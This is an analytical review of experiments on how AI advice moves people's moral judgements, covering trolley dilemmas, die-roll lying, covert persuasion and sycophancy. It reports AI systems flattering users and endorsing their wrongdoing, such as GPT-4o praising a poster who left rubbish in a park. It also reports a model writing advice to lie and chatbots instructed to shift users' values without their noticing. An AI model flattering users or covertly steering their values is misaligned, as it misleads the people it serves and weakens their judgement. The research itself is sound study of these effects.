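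Kidney allocation would allow a better test because some of the questions it raises have checkable answers. Participants could first watch an adviser predict which past transplants had lasted, with half seeing a good forecaster and half a poor one. They would then see the adviser weigh patients' age against their number of dependents, with priorities that either matched or differed from their own. Finally, all participants would get the same recommendation about the same two patients, who differed only in age and number of dependents and had equal chances of a lasting transplant. A good forecasting record gives no reason to follow the adviser on that choice. If participants whose priorities differed from the adviser's still deferred more often to the good forecaster than to the poor one, they would be treating its medical skill as a reason to trust its moral judgment.

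## How far AI advice moves moral judgements

The two versions of the trolley problem are a demanding test of moral advice because most people already approve of switching the trolley onto the side track and disapprove of pushing a stranger off the bridge. Advice that reverses either majority sways people who were leaning the other way, not just the undecided.

### Opposite answers to the same question

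For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, varying the wording slightly and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against, and showed each participant one of the six with either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

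The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. Their follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), reports that in the bridge dilemma, 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it argued against. When the advice was attributed to the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The majority view therefore followed the advice, whichever source people thought it came from. The advice also shifted judgements about the switch, though probably by less, since the test statistics were smaller (z = 3.76 for ChatGPT, compared with 5.37 for the bridge).

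Participants seemed largely unaware of this influence. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The researchers used these answers to work out what each person claimed they would have thought unadvised. These claimed judgements differed according to the advice in both dilemmas, in most cases by about as much as the actual judgements did, although they should have been about the same in every group because the advice was assigned at random. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgement unadvised, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

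Dropping everyone who misremembered the advice may have inflated these results, because the recall questions came after the moral judgement. Someone who read advice to push, decided that pushing was wrong, and later remembered the advice as agreeing with them would have been excluded. Suppose that the advice had no influence and 44% of people approved of pushing. Suppose also that everyone whose judgement matched the advice recalled it correctly, but only half of the others did. Among those who passed the check, 61% would approve after advice to push and 28% after advice not to, which is close to the real result.

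These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that so many participants misremembered in this way. But the same bias could also make people look unaware of an influence that never happened, since they would truthfully say they would have judged the same without advice. Krügel and colleagues registered the exclusion rule in advance, which prevented them from choosing a rule to suit their results but did not remove the bias. An analysis of all 1,851 participants would show how much the bias matters.

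### Where the advice had no effect

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether people moved towards the sacrifice, away from it or both. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group in a study of 1,925 people in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 participants thought it right to pull the lever in the switch version, and 22.5% thought it right to push someone off the bridge. The other 1,814 participants each received advice on one of four questions, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. GPT-4 wrote the advice, and eight students rated it to ensure that the texts for opposite options were about equally persuasive. Participants read that the advice came from either ChatGPT or an expert.

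In the switch version, people moved towards whichever option the advice favoured, and advice attributed to ChatGPT swayed them about as much as advice attributed to an expert. In the bridge version, Ikeda detected no effect (p = 0.306). The sample was too small to rule out a modest shift, but with more than 100 people in each group, a gap of 38 percentage points like the American one would have been clear.

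Ikeda suggests that a logical argument does little to overcome the revulsion people feel at pushing someone to their death, and that people in Japan may resist this kind of persuasion more than Americans do. Both explanations are possible, but unlike the American study, Ikeda does not report excluding people who misremembered the advice. If that exclusion created much of the American result, a study without it would find a smaller effect. This bias cannot explain Ikeda's result for the switch, so that result is firmer evidence that AI advice can change a moral judgement.

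The two questions that were not moral dilemmas also produced mixed results. One offered 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year. Advice to wait worked from either source, while advice to take the money now worked only when it came from an expert. In the other, people chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, 21.6% chose the man. Recommending him raised that share, but recommending the woman changed little. Ikeda takes this as a sign that stereotypes are hard to weaken, although nearly four in five people had chosen the woman without advice, which left little room for that share to rise.

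Ikeda also examined which people advice moves most. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. People who find decisions hard and tend to reconsider them were more likely to change their answer, whether the adviser was an AI or an expert. However, Ikeda counted an answer as changed if it differed from what the person said they would have chosen without advice. If people cannot judge this accurately, as Krügel and colleagues believe, then Ikeda found which people report being influenced, and people who trust AI may still follow its advice more without knowing it.

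### Whether reasons make advice stronger

A chatbot's advice might influence people because it includes arguments. To test this, Krügel and colleagues cut two of the original ChatGPT answers down to the recommendation. They showed people judging the bridge dilemma either a full or a shortened answer, and analysed the responses of the 1,269 who passed the recall questions. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

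| Experiment | Named source | Reasons | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2023 | Moral adviser | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| 2025 | Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| 2025 | Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Participants were no more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice when it gave reasons, although they found the advice more plausible (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without reasons).

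Disclosing that advice comes from an AI clearly does not protect people from it, but may weaken it somewhat. Krügel and colleagues say disclosure makes almost no difference, which the figures suggest is slightly too strong. In both experiments, advice with an argument produced a smaller gap when it was attributed to ChatGPT than when it was attributed to the moral adviser, by 17 points in one and 14 in the other. Either difference could be due to chance, but that is less likely given that both experiments had the same result.

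The researchers think people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a painful choice, and find justifications afterwards. Their evidence comes from participants who followed advice that included an argument. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the source less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19), but rated the identical text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). They may have rated the argument higher to make up for ChatGPT's lack of standing, or they may have expected less from a chatbot in 2023 and been impressed. The wish to escape a painful choice cannot be the whole explanation, because the convicted criminal's advice had little influence in the team's earlier experiments.

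Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that it mattered a great deal whether an AI gave reasons for its answer. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often went along with a group that was unanimously wrong. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, most of them variations on the trolley problem. One group judged alone. A second joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard a recorded synthetic voice that they believed was an AI working on the same task. One of these groups heard only a verdict, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what people usually said alone.

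The researchers measured conformity as the distance between a participant's answers and a reference answer, so lower scores meant more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The first two scores were too close to distinguish, but participants conformed clearly less to the AI that gave no reasons than to either of the others.

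Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without reasons. The human majority mostly changed what people were willing to say aloud, so its effect should be compared with the AI's cautiously. Venerina and colleagues infer that an AI's reasons may change attitudes more deeply and for longer. But participants wrote their answers during the same session, so the experiment could not test how long any change lasted.

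The paper is also unclear on some basic points. It describes the scripted answers as deontological, yet one of the sample justifications favours the option that "preserves more lives", and the discussion section concludes that the AI made people more utilitarian. The paper also says that the reference answers came from the people who judged alone. If so, a small distance from those answers would mean that people resisted the script rather than conformed to it, though the researchers may have reversed the answers first. They give no conformity score for people who judged alone, so readers cannot tell whether the bare AI had any influence.

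If both results are real, the most likely explanation for the difference is that participants in Moscow heard the AI many times. Krügel's participants saw one recommendation about one dilemma, so they could not learn whether the adviser was usually sensible. Venerina's participants heard the AI repeatedly contradict common moral opinion. When it gave no reasons, it could easily seem broken, and some participants guessed in interviews that it had not been trained properly. Giving reasons could make the same verdicts seem carefully considered, and participants who heard reasons described the AI as knowledgeable about ethical norms.

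A bare recommendation to push the stranger was also unpopular and still moved judgements, so the unpopularity of the advice alone cannot explain the difference. The dilemma may matter more. In the bridge case, readers can supply the missing argument themselves, because everyone can see that five deaths are worse than one. That is harder with some of Venerina's dilemmas, such as one about a ship's captain who unknowingly carries a deadly disease. The setting also differed, because an experimenter and a speaking machine were present when participants answered. Each of Venerina's groups had only about 40 people, and small studies that find a difference tend to exaggerate it.

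A direct test would give people ten unfamiliar dilemmas with consistently unusual advice, including reasons for half of the people and only the advice for the rest. If the explanation about repetition is right, the advice should influence both groups equally at first, and a difference should then develop. Across the two experiments, giving reasons left the influence of the advice unchanged or increased it. Neither experiment suggests that explanations protect people, though reasons could help someone spot a bad argument.

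### Which advice moves people

Models often favour the option with the best total outcome, but *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found that people followed this kind of utilitarian advice less readily than deontological advice, which appeals to duty. In the dissertation's first study, 1,168 people, mostly university students in Germany, faced nine dilemmas with advice from an AI, advice from a human expert or no advice. The advice for each dilemma was randomly either utilitarian or deontological. ChatGPT wrote all of it, giving a cautious recommendation and a short reason each time. Wolff later excluded one dilemma because more than 90% of people gave the same answer.

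Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it came from the AI and by 78% when it came from the human. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect from either source. For a typical person and dilemma, Wolff's fitted model puts the chance of a deontological choice at about 42% without advice, 56% after deontological AI advice and 42% after utilitarian AI advice. Opposite verdicts therefore produced a gap of 14 percentage points, about a third of the gaps that Krügel and colleagues found when ChatGPT gave arguments with its advice.

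Wolff suggests that spelling out why someone should die draws attention to the harm and makes people resist the advice. The study cannot test this because all the advice came with reasons. In the 2025 bridge experiment, when ChatGPT recommended pushing, approval of pushing was 70% with reasons and 77% without them, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The same results could also have occurred if reading any advice made people more cautious, whatever it recommended, and each kind of advice then shifted judgements equally far in its own direction. The shift from utilitarian advice would have cancelled out the extra caution, so that advice would have seemed to have no effect. Adding a group that read a neutral discussion of each dilemma, without a recommendation, would help to settle this. The average also combines very different choices. Two of the eight remaining dilemmas,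 one about taking a train or a bus and the other about choosing a scenic route, were not moral ones, so calling either option deontological is hard to justify.

Other evidence, including the 12-country study of trust in AI advisers, supports some advantage for deontological advice. In Wolff's fourth study, participants made a decision, read advice and then decided again. In dilemmas about sacrificing someone, those who had first chosen the utilitarian option were particularly likely to change their minds when the advice opposed them. The advantage may be limited to dilemmas about sacrifice, because both altruistic and selfish advice changed decisions in Wolff's second study, which used 20 everyday dilemmas.

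People more readily accept advice that fits a rule they already hold, so an adviser that favours sacrificing some people to save others may persuade fewer people than one would expect from its verdicts. This gives people some protection against a utilitarian adviser, but none against one that is too rigid, such as a model that keeps recommending inaction.

### Opposing advice and lasting effects

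Utilitarian advice swayed many of the military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop*. The 62 cadets had worked on command exercises for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 with a person. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing the civilians meant about 4 million deaths in total instead of 6 million. Most cadets initially chose one of the compromises in between.

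The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer. When it then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer. The robot and the human adviser had about the same effect.

The three months of teamwork came before the dilemma, and participants gave all three answers during the same task. The study therefore shows how easily new advice can undo old advice, but not how long the effect of either would have lasted. The paper describes the 14 cadets who did not return to their first answer as having made a lasting change, but the study cannot show that the change lasted.

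The opposing advice also did more than cancel the earlier recommendation. About two thirds of the cadets finished with their original answer, but nearly all the rest finished with one that protected civilians more. They may have found the case for civilians stronger, or they may have given more weight to the advice they heard last. Every cadet heard the advice in the same order, so the results cannot separate these explanations. Giving half the cadets the civilian-protecting advice first would have separated them.

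Krügel and colleagues recommend that users protect themselves by asking a chatbot for alternative arguments. But if the last argument has an advantage, this may just replace one undue influence with another. Showing both sides together would avoid the problem of order. Wolff came close to this in a third study by showing people advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, people mostly followed them. When they conflicted, people's choice depended on what each recommended and how helpful it seemed, not on which was the AI. None of these studies compared showing opposing advice together with showing it in sequence, so it remains a guess that showing it together works better.

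*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides better evidence on duration. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. In four of the conversations, the chatbot was instructed to make the participant's judgement either stricter or more lenient, and in the other four it did not try to change it. Only the persuasive conversations changed participants' ratings, in both directions. Participants did not notice the attempt and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

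Two weeks later, the effect had grown. The standardised effect sizes were 0.74 to 1.58 straight after the conversations and 1.04 to 2.07 at the follow-up. This is surprising, because one would expect the effect of a short conversation to fade. People may have kept thinking about the arguments. A standardised effect can also grow because people's answers become more alike, even if the average shift stays the same. In either case, a short conversation can affect moral judgements for at least two weeks. But the sample was small, and an ordinary adviser is not instructed to change its user's mind. The conversations also did not change participants' views on punishment, so a shift in one moral judgement need not carry over to related ones.

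### Telling people what they value

An AI can also try to influence a choice without recommending anything, by telling people what they care about. Chan and colleagues tested this in three experiments on kidney allocation. Participants repeatedly chose between a patient who would live longer after the transplant and one who had more dependent children. A supposed AI randomly told some that they cared about life expectancy and others that they cared about dependents.

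In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, received their assessment and made the same ten choices again, but the assessment had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that participants had already settled on a rule, so in the second experiment 322 people got the assessment before making any choices. People whom the AI described as valuing life expectancy more chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% of the time for people who received no assessment. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Telling people that they valued dependents more made no reliable difference.

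The third experiment, with 369 people, added an assessment that supposedly came from expert psychologists. The share of choices favouring life expectancy was 40% without an assessment, 45% after the AI's and 60% after the psychologists'. Only the increase after the psychologists' assessment was clearly larger than chance would explain. The study offers weak evidence that an AI can change moral choices in this way, and fairly good evidence that experts can. Only the psychologists were described as "expert", so the study can't show whether people resist the AI because it is an AI. A person who has just confided in a chatbot for an hour may also find its opinion of their values more credible than an unknown program's.

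### How much the objections matter

All the dilemmas in these experiments were hypothetical, and people may answer more casually when nothing is at stake. Trolley cases are also far from the questions people bring to chatbots, although advice changed choices in Wolff's everyday dilemmas too. The war dilemma was more realistic because the cadets had just finished a command exercise, but they still knew that no lives depended on their choices. The best evidence on moral choices with real consequences comes from experiments on cheating for money, which concern honesty more than hard dilemmas.

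Participants may also follow advice because they think the experimenter wants them to. This is a reasonable worry about the cadets, whose adviser reversed its recommendation halfway through the task. It explains Ikeda's results less well, because people who wanted to please the researcher should have followed the advice about the bridge as well as the advice about the switch. It also explains the first experiment by Chan and colleagues less well, because participants could easily have changed their second set of answers to please the researcher but did not. This motive is even less likely among the persuasive chatbot's participants, who did not notice that it was trying to change their minds.

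Another possibility is that advice mostly moves people who have no firm opinion. Ikeda's results fit this, since unadvised people split evenly on the switch and leaned heavily against pushing. People also change their answers to controversial kidney cases without any advice, so some judgements are easy to move. But weak opinions cannot explain everything, because Wolff's participants changed decisions they had already made, and *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports substantial changes when younger and older adults read an AI's case against their own judgement. That study had no comparable human adviser, so a person making the same case might have been just as persuasive.

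Advice would matter even if it moved only undecided people, because models differ from people mostly on divisive questions, which many people are unsure about.

Both of Krügel's experiments used advice written by an old model, the ChatGPT of December 2022. By the time of the follow-up paper, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side. But the experiments tested how people respond to a fixed text, so the model's age matters less than it might seem. If a single sentence from an early chatbot could shift judgements, a model that writes better is unlikely to have less influence. Newer models can also answer a user's doubts one by one, which a fixed text cannot do.

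A more consistent model could have a greater effect on society than ChatGPT, which Krügel and colleagues criticise for its inconsistency. An adviser that recommends pushing the stranger half of the time and advises against it the other half affects individuals, but much of its influence cancels out across users. At the rates in the 2023 experiment, about 44% of its users would approve of pushing, compared with 63% if it always recommended pushing and 25% if it always opposed it.

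## Advice that excuses bad conduct

When people make moral choices in their own lives, one option is often more profitable or more flattering than the other, whereas they gain nothing from either answer to a trolley dilemma. An adviser that recommends the more profitable or flattering option gives them an excuse to choose it. Researchers have tested this with advice to lie for money and with advisers that take the user's side in a quarrel.

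### Lying about a die roll

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked participants to roll a die in private and report the number. A reported 1 was worth £0.50 and a reported 6 was worth £3, so participants could earn more by lying, although the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of participants. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but they could estimate how much a group had lied, because honest reports average 3.5 and about one in six is a 6.

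The researchers asked 367 people to write a short piece of advice for someone doing the task. Some writers could earn a bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a 6. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open language model, on these texts and had it write similar ones. They screened the human and AI texts in the same way and kept 20 of each kind. Another 1,817 people did the task in nine groups of about 200. One group got no advice. Of the rest, half knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice, and half knew only that the two were equally likely. The table shows the results for people who did not know the source.

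| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes |
|---|---|---|
| (Expected if everyone is honest) | 3.50 | 16.7% |
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| To be honest, from an AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| To lie, from an AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

Advice to lie raised reports by about as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. The AI's advice more than doubled overreporting, from 0.48 to 1.09 points above the honest average of 3.5. Leib and colleagues describe this as a rise of about 15% in the average report, which makes the effect sound smaller than it was.

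The sixes give a rough idea of how many people lied. If everyone who rolled a 6 reported it, and a share x of the others falsely claimed a 6, the share of sixes is

1/6 + (5/6)x.

That puts x at about 5% without advice and 19% after the AI's advice to lie. The true share of liars is probably higher, because some will have claimed a 4 or a 5.

Advice to be honest made no detectable difference. The experiment cannot rule out a useful effect, since the 95% interval for the AI-written advice includes a fall of up to 0.28 points, more than half of the overreporting without advice. Knowing the source did not matter either. After AI advice to lie, people who knew an AI had written it reported 4.61 on average, compared with 4.59 for those who did not know. When the researchers asked people who had not been told the source to guess it, 401 out of 803 guessed correctly, no better than chance.

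Leib and colleagues think that advice to lie serves as a justification for lying. Among people who knew the source of the advice, those advised to lie rated overreporting as more justifiable (41 versus 28 out of 100) and more common (76 versus 67) than those advised to be honest did. They gave these ratings after reporting their number, so some may have been defending what they had just done. But even those advised to lie considered overreporting fairly inappropriate on average (34 out of 100 for appropriateness), and many did it anyway because it also paid.

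Only the researchers lost money from the lies in this experiment, and because they supplied the advice, some participants may have taken it as permission to lie. But the game has some bearing on behavior outside the lab, since Leib and colleagues cite work in which people who lied about die rolls were also more likely to dodge fares on public transport. GPT-J is very weak by current standards. A modern chatbot might refuse to recommend lying but could still excuse a lie that someone has already told.

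### Models that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users, flatter them or approve of their actions more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper's first version (2025) contained the same comparison and two of the 2026 version's three experiments on people.

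The researchers used three sets of material. The first was 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had answered. The second was 2,000 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole" in which the top comment blamed the poster. In one post, according to The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top commenter explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." The third set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work.

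The main finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 48 points more often, or roughly 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts. Both rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which were the majority. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the requests. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting the replies produced the same pattern.

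On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, compared with 0% for the human verdicts. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards users than it looks, because the researchers picked only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. A model that answered at random would have sided with half of them. To show a bias, researchers would also need posts where the forum had sided with the poster. Alternatively, they could describe the same conflict from each side and count how often the model sides with both narrators. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) includes such a test among its benchmarks. The gap on requests for advice is better evidence of a bias, because some of the human replies to those requests sided with the user and others did not.

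Newer models differ considerably in how sycophantic they are. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had ten models from 2025 and 2026 respond to 20 real conflicts and then rate all the responses for sycophancy on a seven-point scale. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Most models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. However, the scale partly measures whether a response matched the user's point of view, so a model also scores higher for agreeing with someone who is right.

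Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. These rates aren't comparable with those from Cheng and colleagues, who chose many cases in which the user was probably in the wrong.

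### What approval does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being one of four Reddit posters whom the forum had blamed, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and unacceptable.

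Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table shows the difference in ratings between participants who got approval and those who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
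| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a disapproving reply and 50% after an approving one. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which makes sense because they already had a view of what had happened and knew far more about it than the AI did. As in the trolley experiments, labelling the reply as AI or human did not detectably change its influence. A warm, chatty style made no detectable difference either.

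Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI makes people more convinced that they are right and less willing to make amends. But the experiments show only that approval and disapproval lead to different results. None included a neutral adviser or a group without advice, so much of the difference could come from disapproval making people more apologetic. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

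Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral adviser, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from feeling right or wanting to apologise, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier ones. But it suggests that some of the harm appears only in comparison with an adviser that criticises the user.

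The same researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those with an AI discussed personal problems 12 times with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The conversations concerned possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and participants reported stronger intentions to follow the sycophantic AI's advice than the other AIs'. The sycophantic AI left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also came closer to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. They did not spend less time with other people or become less humble about their opinions.

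### Why users rarely notice

Users can detect most misaligned advisers because the advice conflicts with their own judgment. A sycophantic adviser agrees with the user, so someone who checks its verdicts against their own will find no mismatch. Its verdicts differ from what most other people would say, but the user doesn't hear those views in a private conversation. Two people in a quarrel could also notice the problem if they consulted the same adviser and compared its answers, but people who have fallen out are unlikely to do that.

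The switch rate doesn't include changes in confidence, so it would not reflect this influence even if the adviser's approval led someone to drop a planned apology.

The person loses the information that an independent opinion would have given them. Suppose someone is 60% sure they were in the right. If an adviser who judges such cases correctly 80% of the time agrees, they can be 86% sure. Now suppose the adviser approves of everyone who was right and 51% of those who were wrong, the rate at which the models cleared the Reddit posters. Its approval should raise the person's confidence only to 75%. If the adviser approves of everyone, its approval should leave their confidence at 60%. A user who mistakes either of these last two advisers for the independent one will be too confident.

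The wording of the replies encourages that mistake. According to Stanford University (2026), the replies seldom included an outright statement that the user was right, and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model's reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", and then described an interest in the true dynamics of the relationship. Participants in the experiments called the approving AI objective, fair or honest about as often as the disapproving one. In the second experiment, approval had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, although some of them may have thought it objective because it had convinced them.

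Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Users can easily overlook this omission because they usually tell the story from their own side.

### What user ratings reward

Participants in the live chat rated the approving AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than the disapproving AI's. They trusted its ability 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that this gives developers a poor incentive, because they train models partly on what users like, and approval keeps users coming back. A rating given at the end of a chat also cannot reflect what later happens to the relationship, and the other person in the quarrel gives no rating.

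The experiments did not test whether such ratings make models more sycophantic. They also compared only approval and disapproval, and studies with options in between have more complicated results. Yu and Rau had 1,003 people read replies to conflicts at five levels of support, from critical to gushing. Ratings of trust and competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the replies became flattering. This suggests that users would give lower ratings to a model that flattered them too much.

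Naveed and Fain found that making a chatbot less sycophantic lowered users' ratings of it, but making it more sycophantic did not clearly raise them. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, while 198 others used it for feedback on emails. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement. When challenged, it stuck to correct answers far more often than the default model, but users found it less respectful and less satisfying, and trusted it less. Users rated two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest advantage. The default model was also quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so it may already have been close to the level users like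 best.

People also seem to like more approval when the problem is their own. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI had given the most useful advice. Yu and Rau's participants, by contrast, were reading about other people's conflicts, and flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else.

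User ratings therefore seem to favour a moderate amount of approval, and probably do not push models towards ever more flattery. A developer whose model gives less approval than that seems likely to get lower ratings, even where an honest adviser would have to give less.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings as a remedy in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do this and that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

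The first label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit labels slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their opinion of its objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of the AI without reducing its influence.

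The results do not show that warnings affect only perceptions. The explicit labels reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they reduced perceived objectivity (0.11). One effect was statistically significant and the other was not, but they are too similar to support that conclusion. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15, and the results for people's sense of being right do not rule that out. Even so, a reduction of 0.09 would be small compared with the gap between approval and disapproval in the earlier live-chat experiment, which was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging by its confidence interval.

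Changing the model looks more promising. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which it trained on new examples of guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and that sycophancy also fell on other topics. This shows that a developer can reduce sycophancy despite having an incentive not to. However, Anthropic measured the model's replies, so the result does not show whether users became any more willing to apologise.

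### When approval is deserved

Sometimes a person who asks for advice mainly needs support, and sometimes they did nothing wrong. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which the biologist Shaoshuai Meng objects that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people respond to one another in real life, where they flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic AI might also seem less empathetic.

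The first objection has some force. Strangers on Reddit have heard one side of the story, owe the poster nothing and may enjoy passing judgement, so a friend would probably be kinder. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single group is a perfect standard. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with judgements from online workers. Their defence is reasonable when someone wants an impartial opinion but less convincing when someone wants comfort, and the same chatbot has to serve both kinds of user.

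The objection is more serious for the live-chat experiment, where nobody knew who had been at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved well. For them, feeling more in the right was an improvement, and an apology may have been unnecessary. Someone who always takes the blame in a bad relationship could benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. The experiment shows that an AI's stance changes how people see their own conduct, but not how often it makes their view less accurate. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, though only for those who accept the forum's verdict.

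Meng's worry about empathy seems easier to address, because an adviser can be kind to someone without endorsing what they did. In the first experiment, some of the warm replies were disapproving, and the friendly tone did not detectably weaken the effect of disapproval on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. Yu and Rau's participants found mildly supportive replies warmer than critical ones and, in most kinds of conflict, warmer than flattering ones. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where people most often need to hear the other side and where the most extravagant praise regained some of its warmth.
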